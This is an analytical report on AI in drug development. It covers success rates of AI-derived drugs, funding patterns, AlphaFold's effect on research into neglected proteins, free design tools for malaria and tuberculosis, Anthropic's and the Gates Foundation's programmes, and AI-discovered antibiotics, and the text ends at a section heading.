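Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, expects AI to do much more for drug development than it did for rentosertib. He thinks it could cut the time from finished candidate to approval from about 12 years to seven or eight, and double the success rate from 8 to 16 percent. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs*, he attributes about 40 percent of development time to waiting for information and to slow operations, both of which AI could reduce. The rest goes to animal tests and human trials, which he expects to take about as long as they do now. Removing all of the 40 percent would leave 7.2 years, so his forecast assumes that AI eliminates nearly all the avoidable delay. He was speaking at an event where Anthropic, which was also starting its own programmes for neglected diseases, presented a science product.

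The best-known evidence on success rates, now mostly of historical interest, is a 2024 Boston Consulting Group analysis by Jayatunga and colleagues, which found high pass rates in Phase 1 and ordinary ones in Phase 2. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* reports the counts behind those rates. Of 75 AI-derived compounds that had entered trials since 2015, only 24 had Phase 1 results, and 21 of those passed. Ten had Phase 2 results, and four passed. With so few drugs, the true Phase 1 rate could be anywhere from about 68 to 97 percent, and the true Phase 2 rate from 12 to 74 percent.

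Newer figures show a smaller advantage in Phase 1. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that 75 percent of AI-enabled drugs at small companies passed Phase 1 over the latest three years, well above the rate for similar companies that did not use AI. The two groups did about equally well in Phase 2, and too few drugs had finished Phase 3 to compare. The industry's overall success rate had not changed. IQVIA counted only drugs for which it could verify the use of AI, so this sample is also small.

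Estimates of how much AI has raised a drug's overall chance of approval range from about 1.25 times the usual chance to roughly double, depending on the success rates used for comparison. ProMarket reports that Boston Consulting Group estimated a roughly twofold increase, from 5–10 percent to 9–18 percent, assuming that AI-derived drugs pass Phase 3 at the normal rate. The same trial results imply about 1.6 times the usual chance if the comparison uses Sertkaya and colleagues' rates of 60 percent in Phase 1 and 36 percent in Phase 2. The increase is twofold if the usual Phase 2 rate is instead 29 percent, the industry average that the data firm PitchBook uses in BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*. It is only about 1.25 times with IQVIA's Phase 1 rate of 75 percent and no advantage for AI-derived drugs in Phase 2. This last figure uses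 the most recent data and is probably the safest for planning.

The advantage probably fades because success in Phase 1 depends mainly on the molecule, while success in Phase 2 also depends on whether blocking the target helps patients. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* concludes that AI has become good at designing molecules with drug-like properties but cannot yet identify which targets matter.

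Even the Phase 1 results may overstate AI's contribution. The largest group of programmes in IQVIA's sample used AI to design a molecule, typically against a known target. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* summarises an argument by Bender and colleagues that drugs based on familiar biology and chemistry are less likely to cause unexpected safety problems, whoever designs them. If so, the high pass rates may not carry over to neglected diseases whose biology is poorly understood.

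Several prominent AI-derived drugs have already failed. Recursion, one of the best-known companies in the field, dropped its lead drug in 2025 after early signs of benefit did not last. *AI in Drug Discovery*, a review, reports that Exscientia stopped a programme when a competitor's data suggested that the approach had little effect, and that BenevolentAI cut 30 percent of its staff after its lead drug failed. According to *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026), a Verge Genomics drug for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal nerve disease, got no further than an early trial. Ordinary drugs fail in the same ways, so these cases don't count heavily against AI, but they show that trials of a cheaply found candidate can still cost a great deal.

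### Zasocitinib and the "AI-discovered" label

By November 2026 the FDA had not approved any drug that AI discovered or designed. Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, is the closest to approval. Nimbus Therapeutics discovered it, and the Japanese company Takeda took it through the late trials. In two Phase 3 trials, 69 to 71 percent of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13 percent on placebo. The FDA has given the application a priority review and should decide in the first quarter of 2027. Europe's regulator is also reviewing the drug.

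If the FDA approves zasocitinib, many people will call it the first approved AI drug. Nimbus objects to that description. Its researchers assessed more than 13,000 compounds by combining machine learning with physics-based simulations of how molecules bind. Their target, the protein TYK2, was already known to drug developers as a target. According to AIAIAI.FYI, Peter Tummino, the company's president of research and development, told the trade publication PharmaVoice that he would not call a compound from 2020 the "first AI-approved drug".

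Tummino's caution seems right. Machine learning helped Nimbus choose among molecules, but zasocitinib's approval would be weak evidence about whether AI can find new targets. Rentosertib is a better test of that, because researchers used software to propose both its target and its structure. Zasocitinib's approval would also be weak evidence about neglected diseases, because psoriasis already has paying patients. PharmaVoice described the drug as a $4 billion bet for Takeda.

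### Where the money goes

Investment in AI drug discovery has grown sharply over the past two years. According to New Market Pitch's *What are the fundraising trends in the AI in drug discovery market?* (2026), investors bought $1.53 billion of shares in specialist companies in 2024 and $2.69 billion in 2025. On November 17, 2026, Isomorphic Labs announced a $5 billion round, almost twice the 2025 total. The company, a sister company of Google DeepMind, which developed the protein-structure program AlphaFold, plans to use the money to improve its drug-design software and bring its drugs to human trials. By comparison, the world spent $3.9 billion on neglected disease research in 2022, according to the Duke figures, though Isomorphic will presumably spread its spending over several years.

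Large drug companies mostly pay for AI-designed drugs in instalments. In October 2026 AstraZeneca agreed to pay the AI company insitro $40 million upfront and up to $1.46 billion more if the drugs meet development and sales goals. So insitro is guaranteed less than 3 percent of the possible total, and most of its reward depends on the results of any trials, which AstraZeneca will run.

No complete public count of AI-derived drugs by disease exists, but cancer dominates the partial ones. About half of the trials in Jayatunga and colleagues' 2024 analysis were for cancer. World Pharma Today reports a count by the research firm IDTechEx in which neurology and inflammatory diseases were the largest areas after cancer, with 13 and 12 percent of candidates.

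The rest of the industry has similar priorities. The data firm Citeline counted 9,036 cancer programmes for 2026, according to BioSpace's *Pharma Pipeline Stalls for First Time in Decades*. That is 39 percent of the total of 22,940 drugs in development reported in Fierce Pharma's *Biopharma R&D pipeline shrinks for 1st time in 30 years* (2026). There were 7,618 programmes for rare diseases, a category that overlaps with cancer. If anything, AI companies seem to concentrate more on cancer than other companies do.

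The table adds seven individual companies for which *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026* (Dogum) or *AI in drug discovery and development* (pharmaphorum) reported both new funding and the diseases they were working on. Companies that make the news are not a random sample, and most have other programmes.

| Company | Diseases | Recent funding |
|---|---|---|
| Isomorphic Labs | Cancer, immune diseases | $5 billion from investors |
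| Insilico Medicine | Lung fibrosis, immune diseases of the nervous system | $293 million from its stock-market listing |
| Pathos AI | Cancer | $237 million from investors |
| Iambic Therapeutics | Breast, lung and ovarian cancer | $150 million from its stock-market listing |
| insitro | Fatty liver disease, heart-muscle disease | $40 million upfront from AstraZeneca |
| PsiThera | Immune diseases | $25 million from investors |
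| DaltonTx | Tuberculosis | Undisclosed grant from the Gates Foundation |

As the ranking argument predicts, all six companies with commercial funding chose diseases that are common in rich countries or that rich countries pay well to treat, and the only company working on a neglected disease has a grant from a charity.

Subsidies may further encourage companies to develop drugs for rare diseases. Besides protection from competition, the United States gives developers of these drugs tax credits and lower fees. Michael Santoro argues in ProMarket that cheap drug candidates will lead companies to apply for rare-disease status far more often. Some may divide a common disease into small groups of patients to qualify, then sell the drug widely. That would increase the number of rare-disease drugs without helping people whom companies had left out.

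### Whether the methods spread

Supporters of commercial development can reply that new technology usually goes first to customers who can pay for it, and that profits from cancer drugs pay for better software, which then becomes cheap enough for everyone else. Narasimhan argues that because large drug companies spend $150 billion to $200 billion a year on research, even a modest rise in their success rate could lead to treatments for more diseases.

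Some of the software has spread. Insilico has published the code of an early molecule-design program for other researchers to build on. Boltz, a company that grew out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives away AI models of how biological molecules behave and still raised $110 million in November 2026. Six of the 20 largest drug companies work with Boltz. Santoro notes that so many companies can now design molecules that the returns are falling, which should make molecule design cheaper for non-profits.

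DaltonTx, a London start-up, shows how commercial methods can be applied to a neglected disease. It is using its AI system to screen compounds against the bacterium that causes tuberculosis. Together with Ersilia, a non-profit, it plans to publish the resulting models, methods and data so that laboratories with less money can use them. But the Gates Foundation is paying for this work, and its grant covers only the search for chemical starting points. If the search succeeds, someone will still have to develop them into a drug candidate and pay for its trials.

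## Free AI tools and donated AI for neglected diseases

Scientists who study neglected parasites can rarely afford commercial drug-design software. If AI companies give their tools away, these scientists can use much the same methods as drug companies, and research might move towards diseases whose patients can't pay for treatment. The best evidence comes from AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Google DeepMind released it for free in July 2021.

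### What AlphaFold predicts and who may use it

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Knowing the shape helps researchers understand what the protein does and where a drug might attach to it. Finding the shape by experiment takes months or years and can cost $100,000 or more, according to *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026). Since the 1970s, scientists have solved about 130,000 unique structures this way, a tiny fraction of known proteins. AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, using related proteins as a guide, and is often nearly as accurate as an experiment.

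Google DeepMind gave away AlphaFold and a database of its predictions, which covers 200 million proteins according to Innovation Growth Lab (2025). Anyone may use them, including companies that hope to sell a drug. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that more than 35,000 papers have cited AlphaFold.

AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, has stricter terms. It predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including the small molecules that make up most pills (*The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, 2026), which makes it more useful for drug design and more commercially valuable. Universities and non-profits such as DNDi can use it for free, but only for non-commercial work, and the drug companies DNDi works with do not qualify. This is less of an obstacle than it would have been in 2021 because there are free rivals, such as Boltz's models.

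DNDi was one of AlphaFold 2's first users. It wanted the structures of parasite proteins to help it find drugs for Chagas disease and leishmaniasis, two parasitic diseases that mostly affect poor people. If chemists already have a compound that kills a parasite, a predicted structure can suggest how the compound attaches to its target and which changes might make it attach more tightly, though the chemists still have to make and test each new version.

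### Did scientists study different proteins?

The release of AlphaFold 2 works well as a natural experiment because its predictions added little for proteins that already had a structure from the laboratory but provided the first known structure for others. Hill and Stein compared the two groups in a curated database of about 570,000 proteins, of which 8 percent had an experimental structure before the release. Basic research on the previously unsolved proteins rose by 15 to 40 percent relative to the others, with the largest effects towards the end of the study period.

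Hill and Stein found no shift in early drug research towards proteins with newly predicted structures over three years. They counted published experiments that test whether a compound acts on a particular protein, one of the first steps in finding a drug. The counts are noisy and leave out experiments that companies keep to themselves. Hill and Stein think scientists may first need to learn more about what these proteins do. That seems plausible, because a structure shows where a drug could attach to a protein but not whether attaching there would help a patient.

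Researchers also kept determining structures in the laboratory at about the same rate, using the predictions as a starting point rather than a replacement. When they turn X-ray data into a structure, they can begin with a similar protein's shape instead of building the model from nothing. Among proteins with no relative whose structure had been solved, the use of such starting points rose by 21 percentage points, according to NBER's summary of the study, *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation*.

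Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, studied what structural biologists chose to work on. They grouped 245,396 experimental structures by similarity and counted a structure as novel if nobody had solved a close relative before. The share of novel structures had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. The decline stopped after AlphaFold 2, and by late 2024 the share was 4.4 percentage points above the earlier trend. Papers that cited AlphaFold accounted for most of the change, which was largely absent among proteins for which AlphaFold's predictions were low-confidence.

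Sun and colleagues then examined 248,191 papers that use protein structures for other purposes, such as drug design. One part of the analysis covered roughly 15,000 human genes, nearly half of which scientists had long neglected. The share of papers on these neglected genes had been falling but levelled off after 2021. Sun and colleagues estimate the gain at 29 percent of the 2020 level, but because the share did not rise sharply, much of that gain must be relative to the decline that would otherwise have continued.

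These results are fairly encouraging for little-studied proteins, but they are weaker evidence about neglected diseases, because the two don't always overlap. An obscure human gene may matter most to a cancer company, and a well-known malaria protein may already have several structures. To help patients with Chagas disease, the extra research would have to include the parasite that causes it and then continue into drug discovery, where Hill and Stein found no change.

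Google DeepMind reports that papers linked to AlphaFold 2 are twice as likely to be cited in clinical articles as typical work in structural biology. The figure comes from the Innovation Growth Lab, a research group that acknowledges Google DeepMind's support but says it kept control of its methods. The group's *AI and science are colliding* describes AlphaFold's effect on patents, clinical articles and disease research as only moderate and mixed. AlphaFold papers look much less impressive when compared with other work at the frontier of structural biology than with ordinary work in the field.

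### Why most AI tools favour well-studied subjects

AlphaFold may be unusual. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to identify, from titles and abstracts, which papers used AI, then checked its classifications against expert judgement. It identified 310,957.

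Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers a year than those who did not, received 4.84 times more citations, and began leading research projects 1.37 years earlier. Some of this must reflect the kind of scientist who takes up AI, although the advantage in papers and citations remained when the study compared people with similar early careers. Hao and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the advantage.

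To measure the range of topics, they used software that represents each paper as a point in a 768-dimensional space, with papers on similar subjects close together, and measured how widely batches of papers were spread. The AI papers covered a 4.63 percent narrower range than the others, and the same narrowing appeared in more than 70 percent of over 200 subfields. Papers that cited the same AI study were also 22 percent less likely to engage with each other, which suggests that many groups were working on popular problems in parallel.

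The 4.63 percent figure compares AI papers with other papers, so it does not measure how much science as a whole has narrowed. AI papers were only 0.75 percent of the sample. The narrowing would matter more if most scientists used AI, and the career rewards give them a reason to.

*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) seems to point the other way, finding that research using AI tended to combine ideas in newer ways and to study newer subjects. Both findings can be true, because a hundred papers may each contain something new and still concentrate on the same few diseases. Hao and colleagues found that later work built on a single AI paper covered slightly more ground than work built on other papers, so the narrowing came from where the AI papers started.

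The choice of topics for AI research depended mainly on how much data was available. A topic's popularity and its priority among funders made almost no difference. This puts neglected diseases at a disadvantage, because few companies have paid to test compounds against them. To predict whether a compound will kill a parasite, a model needs results from earlier laboratory tests, including those of compounds that failed. A new compound will probably resemble something in a dataset of 100,000 results, but with only 200, the prediction may be little better than a guess.

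AlphaFold 2 partly avoids this problem because proteins fold according to the same physics in every species, so training on yeast protein structures can help it predict the structures of parasite proteins. It still works less well on proteins with no known relatives, which *AlphaFold two years on* (2024) lists among the remaining challenges.

Sun and colleagues offer a simple model of when a tool will push researchers towards the unknown. A researcher picks the project with the highest expected payoff,

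h(z) × V − c

where z is the project's distance from what scientists already know, h is the chance of success, V is the value of succeeding and c is the cost. What counts is the ratio of h with AI to h without it. If the ratio is higher for familiar projects, the tool draws people towards them. If it is higher for unfamiliar ones, the tool draws people away.

The table uses invented numbers. Success is worth 100 for a familiar protein and 300 for an unfamiliar one, and either project costs 10.

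| Tool | Familiar protein | Unfamiliar protein |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 40% chance, payoff 30 | 10% chance, payoff 20 |
| AI that helps most with familiar proteins | 60% chance, payoff 50 | 12% chance, payoff 26 |
| AI that helps most with unfamiliar proteins | 44% chance, payoff 34 | 20% chance, payoff 50 |

Both kinds of tool improve the odds for the unfamiliar protein, but only the second kind, which appears to include AlphaFold 2, makes it the better choice.

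V depends on who is choosing. An academic may value a discovery about a parasite as highly as any other. For a company, if the people with the disease cannot pay, V might be 30 instead of 300, and the payoff would be –4 even with the better tool. This would explain why basic research on new proteins grew while drug research did not, though a delay would explain it too.

### A free design tool for malaria and tuberculosis

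Medicines for Malaria Venture (MMV), a PDP that develops malaria drugs, has tried to deal with the data problem directly. On March 31, 2026, it launched Drug Design for Global Health (dd4gh) with deepmirror, a London software company. The Gates Foundation paid part of the cost. TechInformed reports that eligible researchers working on malaria, tuberculosis and neglected tropical diseases can use dd4gh for free for non-commercial research.

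dd4gh runs in a web browser. It suggests new compounds and predicts how they will behave, so a chemist can decide which ones to make. The laboratory tests those few and enters the results, and the program uses them to improve its next predictions. Most software of this kind is not much use until a laboratory has data of its own. dd4gh comes with models that MMV has already trained on its own collections, as MESA's *Drug Design for Global Health* (2026) describes, so a group can start with none.

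Cullinan (2026) calls the platform open source in the headline, *New Open Source AI Platform Aims to Accelerate Malaria Drug Discovery*. The platform gives approved researchers free access, which is less open than open-source drug discovery, where researchers publish their data and compound designs as they go and anyone may use them.

It is too early to judge dd4gh by the drugs it produces. Insilico took almost 18 months to select rentosertib with a full-time team, and dd4gh has been open for only eight months. MMV's experience with an earlier free tool, which predicts whether a chemical structure will act against malaria, gives some idea of what to expect. In Health Policy Watch's *Can AI democratize the global fight against malaria*, MMV's Jeremy Burrows says that the tool raised the hit rate (the share of tested compounds that work) tenfold in validation tests.

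If one compound in 1,000 normally works, a laboratory that can afford to test 500 will probably find nothing. With a tenfold higher hit rate, it can expect about five hits. That difference could decide whether a small laboratory starts a project at all, though a hit is only the beginning of drug discovery.

MMV and deepmirror developed dd4gh with its intended users. According to Devex's *3 ways AI can support drug innovation and global research equity*, 45 scientists took part in a workshop in Geneva. MMV hopes that researchers from countries with malaria will contribute what they know about patients, health systems and the practical difficulties of drug discovery there.

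The best-known African example is H3D, a drug discovery centre at the University of Cape Town founded by the chemist Kelly Chibale. In 2023 researchers from H3D and Ersilia, the non-profit that also works with DaltonTx, described a set of 15 AI models for malaria and tuberculosis. Some predict whether a compound will kill the microbe, and others predict whether it will dissolve, be broken down by the liver or harm the heart. H3D had no AI capability before the project. The models run on modest computers, and chemists can now use them to check a compound before spending money to make it.

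H3D could do this because it had a decade of its own test results to train the models on. Few other laboratories in Africa have similar data, and free software does not provide it. Chibale also stresses that drug developers know too little about how African patients, who are genetically very diverse, break down medicines. A model trained on data from patients elsewhere may suggest the wrong dose for African patients. A donor who wants AI to help with a neglected disease may therefore do more good by paying for laboratory tests and publishing the results than by paying for another AI tool.

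### Anthropic's own drug programmes

In June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, said it would start looking for drugs itself. It would work on diseases that drug companies consider unprofitable, and only on the stages before human trials. According to The Decoder, Anthropic said this fits its mission and that first-hand experience will help it build better tools for the rest of the industry.

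The second reason is commercial. By September 30, nine of the world's ten largest drug companies were Anthropic customers, each paying at least $100,000 a year (刘, 2026, *一家“一人药企”被Anthropic收购，AI巨头为何纷纷杀入制药业？*, citing Anthropic's share prospectus). A drug programme can therefore benefit Anthropic even if the drug never earns anything, because what the company learns makes Claude easier to sell. No ordinary drug company has this incentive. It makes unprofitable diseases more affordable to study but doesn't favour them, since Anthropic could learn as much from a cancer drug.

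The first programmes Anthropic has described are for rare diseases. Its *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude*, published on October 27, 2026, announced work on rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy. The programmes came from Mithril Medicine, a start-up that Anthropic bought in July for an undisclosed sum.

Mithril had one full-time employee, its founder Cody Tranbarger, and funding from the venture capital firm Atlas Venture. Tranbarger had joined the board of Cure Rare Disease, a charity that develops treatments for conditions with very few patients, and seems to have chosen Mithril's disease because of an interest in such conditions. Eleven outside laboratories did the experiments. Tranbarger used Claude to organise contracts, track shipments, sort data and plan the next steps, according to 字母榜's *只有一个人的制药公司，被Anthropic在IPO前收购了* (2026). Mithril went from an idea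 to a first result in mice in under 18 months.

In both diseases, muscle cells lose their connection to the tissue around them. Mithril's treatment is an antibody that binds the cell at one end and the surrounding tissue at the other, linking the two. The mouse results so far cover only one of the diseases, LAMA2-related congenital muscular dystrophy. Mice on the highest dose had about twice the grip strength of untreated mice. Four of the eight untreated mice died during the experiment, compared with one in the highest-dose group.

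字母榜 does not give the size of the high-dose group. If it was also eight, a difference in deaths at least that large would occur by chance about one time in seven. The doubling of grip strength is more convincing, but many treatments that help mice fail in people. Anthropic expects the first human trial in late 2028 at the earliest.

Much of AI's contribution here was administrative, and that may be the part most relevant to neglected diseases, because PDPs have similar coordinating to do. If one person with Claude can run a programme that once needed a team, a PDP might be able to run more programmes with the same staff. But one company's account of one programme is weak evidence for this, and the laboratory work would be no cheaper.

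Anthropic's outside partners are mostly pursuing ordinary commercial targets. 龙 reports in *Anthropic全面杀入AI制药！收购“一人药企”，联手6大巨头，最新研发进度曝光* that Generate Biomedicines is adapting an immune-cell therapy to solid tumours, Divergence Labs is designing a drug for food allergies, and BigHat Biosciences has been improving antibodies against cancer cells. An employee of XtalPi, an AI drug-discovery company, told 刘 that firms like Anthropic lack laboratories and experimental data that isn't publicly available. XtalPi sells both, so it has an interest in making this claim, but the point about data would apply even more strongly to a tropical disease.

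### Cash, credits and the cost of trials

Anthropic works on diseases of poor countries mainly through a separate partnership with the Gates Foundation. The partners have committed $200 million over four years in grants, Claude usage credits and technical support. They have not published how much of this is cash or how much each will contribute. The largest share goes to health in low- and middle-income countries, and the rest goes to education and to programmes that help people earn more.

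The research will start with polio, human papillomavirus (HPV) and preeclampsia, a dangerous disorder of pregnancy. Scientists will use Claude to screen possible polio vaccines before laboratory development begins. They will also look for treatments for HPV and preeclampsia. According to Anthropic, cervical cancer caused by HPV kills about 350,000 people a year, 90 percent of them in low- and middle-income countries. The partnership will also improve forecasts that help health officials decide where to send treatments for malaria and tuberculosis.

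In January 2026, OpenAI and the Gates Foundation announced Horizon 1000, a $50 million partnership to bring AI into 1,000 primary-care clinics in Africa by 2028, beginning in Rwanda. The partnership provides money, technology and technical support. It may help patients get existing medicines, but it does not search for new ones.

| Programme | What it provides | Diseases |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mithril programmes | Staff and research; budget undisclosed | Two rare muscular dystrophies |
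| Anthropic and Gates Foundation | $200 million in grants, credits and support, shared with education and jobs | Polio, HPV and preeclampsia first |
| OpenAI and Gates Foundation | $50 million in money, technology and support | Primary care; no drug discovery |
| Anthropic's credits for scientists | Up to $50,000 in credits per project | Any eligible research |

Credits are worth less to most recipients than the same amount of cash, because they can be spent only on the donor's AI. They are also cheaper to give, since running the model for one more user costs the company less than the list price. For a laboratory whose main expense is computing, they may be almost as good as money. Protein design laboratories can be in this position. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) reports that the company's earlier design work used up to $10,000 of computing per target,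 more than most protein designers could afford. Anthropic has since used Claude to speed up more than 30 free biology programs, about fourfold on average, and has published the code. If the speedup applied evenly, the same work would cost up to about $2,500 per target.

But credits cannot pay a nurse in Kampala or the factory that makes the doses.

The $200 million also has to cover schools, farming and health forecasting, so only part of it can go to drug development. Even if all of it were cash for drug development, it would come to $50 million a year, or about 1.3 percent of global spending on neglected disease research in 2022. The full sum would pay for about two Phase 3 trials at the average commercial cost, or roughly one to three new drugs at DNDi's costs.

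Rare diseases attract subsidies and high drug prices, which should make it easier to find someone to pay for trials of the muscular dystrophy drugs. Anthropic could fund the trials itself or sell the programmes to a drug company. The first families to benefit would then mostly be in countries that can afford the price.

The three diseases in the Gates partnership differ in how likely they are to attract drug companies. A new polio vaccine would depend on governments and donors to pay for both trials and doses, because almost nobody would buy it privately. An HPV treatment could attract a company, since women in rich countries also get the infections that lead to cervical cancer. Preeclampsia affects women in rich countries too, but drug companies have long avoided trials in pregnant women for fear of harming the baby and being sued. A promising compound might therefore well need a public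 funder, even with a market for it.

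## Antibiotics found with AI

Antibiotics are a direct test of what cheap discovery can do, because university researchers have used AI to find new ones in a field that most large drug companies have left. About five million people a year die with an infection that resists antibiotics, according to *A generative deep learning approach to de novo antibiotic design* (Krishnan, Anahtar and colleagues, 2025). Resistance itself probably causes about a quarter of these deaths, and the other people might have died even if the usual drugs had worked. Between 1980 and 2003, the 15 largest drug companies developed only five new antibacterial drugs. Regulators have authorised 29 antibiotics since 2010, according to *Advances in deep learning for antimicrobial research*, but most recent approvals are variants of older drugs.

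Unlike the neglected diseases in earlier sections, resistant infections affect many patients in rich countries. Companies avoid the field mainly because doctors try not to use new antibiotics.

### Searching existing compounds

Much of the AI work comes from James Collins at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Jonathan Stokes, who worked with Collins and now runs a laboratory at McMaster University in Canada. In *A deep learning approach to antibiotic discovery*, Stokes, Yang and colleagues (2020) first tested 2,335 compounds, mostly approved drugs, on the gut bacterium *E. coli*. About 5 percent stopped it growing. The researchers used these results to train a neural network to predict from a molecule's structure whether it would do the same, then scored 6,111 other compounds already studied as medicines. In laboratory tests, 51 of the 99 highest-scoring compounds stopped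 the bacterium growing, compared with two of the 63 lowest-scoring.

One of the 51 was halicin, which other researchers had investigated as a diabetes treatment. Its structure was unlike that of any existing antibiotic, and laboratory strains did not become resistant to it in 30 days. A halicin cream reduced the bacteria to undetectable levels in five of six mice with infected wounds. Halicin also cleared a gut infection in all four treated mice within four days, while a standard antibiotic did no better than a dummy treatment. Stokes and colleagues then scored 107 million more molecules in four days, far more than any laboratory could test, and tested 23 of them. Eight killed at least one kind of bacterium or slowed its growth.

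Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Deep learning-guided discovery of an antibiotic targeting Acinetobacter baumannii*, found abaucin, an antibiotic against a bacterium that spreads in hospitals. They trained a similar network on about 7,500 compounds, used it to score 6,680 compounds, and tested 240, of which nine were promising. Abaucin suppressed wound infections in mice, but Gartrell, Trigler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Leveraging the lipoprotein trafficking pathway for the development of novel antimicrobials* that it did so only when applied directly to the wound. A drug for pneumonia or a bloodstream infection would have to work from inside the body.

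Abaucin kills *A. baumannii* and spares most other bacteria, including helpful ones. This selectivity is good for patients but bad for sales, because doctors can prescribe it only when they know which bacterium they are treating.

Neither compound seems to have entered a human trial. The newsletter AMR.Solutions (2023) covered both in a series called "Chemicals vs. Drugs". Many chemicals, including bleach, kill bacteria, but a drug must also reach the infection at a dose that does not harm the patient, and many promising compounds fail at this point.

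### Designing new compounds

Krishnan and colleagues, a team led by Collins, used AI to design new molecules. For gonorrhoea, they scored 45 million chemical fragments, picked one that appeared in compounds active against the bacterium, and had two programs build it into complete molecules. For *Staphylococcus aureus*, whose drug-resistant form is known as MRSA, the programs started from almost nothing. Together the programs produced 36 million designs.

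Making the compounds was much harder than designing them. The gonorrhoea search yielded about 7.5 million designs, which software filtered to fewer than 1,000. The team consulted chemical suppliers on 80 of these, tried to make 27 and succeeded with two. One of the two, NG1, killed the bacterium. The team had more success with *S. aureus*, making 22 compounds, six of which were active. DN1 was the most potent.

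The paper's summary covers these 24 compounds, seven of them active, but leaves out another attempt, which started from a fragment active against *S. aureus*. None of the first five designs was practical to make, so the team simplified the fragment and made 16 more compounds. Only one was active, and only at the highest concentration tested. Counting this attempt, the programs produced about 58 million designs, and eight of the 40 compounds made showed some activity.

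NG1 cut the number of bacteria in infected mice about a thousandfold. DN1 cut MRSA in skin wounds about tenfold, roughly the same as an existing antibiotic. MIT News' *Using generative AI, researchers design compounds that can kill drug-resistant bacteria* says that DN1 cleared the infection, which overstates a tenfold reduction. In both tests the researchers put the compound directly on the infected area.

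Improving the compounds will take more chemistry. The team tested 78 variants of NG1. None was as potent as NG1, although one was less toxic to human cells. In August 2025, Phare Bio, a non-profit that Collins co-founded, was modifying NG1 and DN1. In 2024, the US health research agency ARPA-H had committed up to $27 million to Phare Bio's work with Collins' group. At average costs, the full amount would pay for one compound's safety testing, Phase 1 and part of Phase 2, if none of it were spent on discovery.

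Stokes' group has tried to avoid designing molecules that nobody can make. Its program SyntheMol-RL assembles molecules from ingredients that suppliers sell, using known reactions. Space Daily's *A McMaster University AI model called SyntheMol-RL designed a new antibiotic candidate* (2026) puts the number of possible compounds at 46 billion, though the program does not have to score each one. The researchers made 79 compounds, and 13 were potent against *S. aureus*. One of them, synthecin, worked on infected wounds in mice. The problem of making the molecules therefore looks solvable, but synthecin is at the same early stage as the others.

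### Enterololin and the search for a target

Enterololin, also from Stokes' group, was found in an ordinary laboratory screen, although it is often called an AI discovery. Catacutan and colleagues (2025), in *Discovery and artificial intelligence-guided mechanistic elucidation of a narrow-spectrum antibiotic*, tested 10,747 compounds against a type of *E. coli* common in people with Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the gut. To learn how enterololin works, they used an AI program, DiffDock, which predicted in under two minutes that the compound blocks a group of proteins the bacterium uses to build its outer membrane. Experiments confirmed the prediction.

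In *Researchers discover new antibiotic for IBD* (Dillon 2025), Stokes says a study of this kind can take two years and cost about $2 million. This one took six months and cost $60,000. The saving is useful but small compared with the total cost of development. If an approved anti-infective costs $379 million and 8.5 percent of candidates succeed, each candidate costs about $32 million on average, and the saving is about 6 percent of that.

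Mice given enterololin recovered faster than mice given the antibiotic vancomycin and kept more of their helpful gut bacteria, according to MIT's *AI maps how a new antibiotic targets gut bacteria* (2025). But enterololin does not easily enter *E. coli* on its own. Gartrell and colleagues report that adding a second compound, SPR741, which opens the bacterium's outer membrane, lowered the concentration of enterololin needed about 500-fold. Neither compound is an approved drug, so the developers must either test the two together or redesign enterololin to work alone.

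Stokes' company, Stoked Bio, has licensed enterololin and hopes to have it ready for human trials by late 2028. Targeting Crohn's disease probably helps the drug commercially, because patients need treatment for decades and health systems in rich countries already pay high prices for it. A non-profit is developing NG1 and DN1, which treat short infections that cheap drugs usually cure.

### Newer searches

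A group at Imperial College London used three AI models to search almost 7,000 existing drugs for any that might work against *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, a common cause of pneumonia and meningitis. They tested 11, and nine strongly reduced the bacterium's growth, according to pharmaphorum's *AI spots drugs that may be repurposed for priority pathogen* (2026). The most promising, thiostrepton, is a veterinary antibiotic known since the 1950s, so its activity is not very surprising. Its age also means its basic patents expired long ago, which would make it hard for a company to recover the cost of human trials.

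In October 2026 Radical Numerics (2026) announced that a patient with a resistant *E. coli* infection had received phages (viruses that infect bacteria) designed with its Omnii-1 model. The phages killed the patient's bacteria in the laboratory, but the company has not said whether the treatment helped, according to EconoTimes' *Radical Numerics Says AI-Designed Phages Were Given to One Patient* (2026). Phages made for one person could avoid some of the delays of ordinary drug development, but they would be hard to provide cheaply to millions.

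| Compound | Compounds searched | Tested in the laboratory | Result in mice | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halicin | 6,111 existing | 99 top-scoring, 51 active | Cleared gut infections in four of four | Animal tests |
| Abaucin | 6,680 existing | 240, nine promising | Suppressed wound infections | Animal tests |
| NG1 | 7.5 million generated | 2, one active | About 1,000 times fewer bacteria | Phare Bio is modifying it |
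| DN1 | 29 million generated | 22, six active | About 10 times fewer bacteria | Phare Bio is modifying it |
| Enterololin | None by AI | 10,747 | Faster recovery than with vancomycin | Stoked Bio is modifying it |
| Synthecin | 46 billion possible designs | 79, 13 potent | Reduced wound infections | Animal tests |

### Why a good antibiotic earns little

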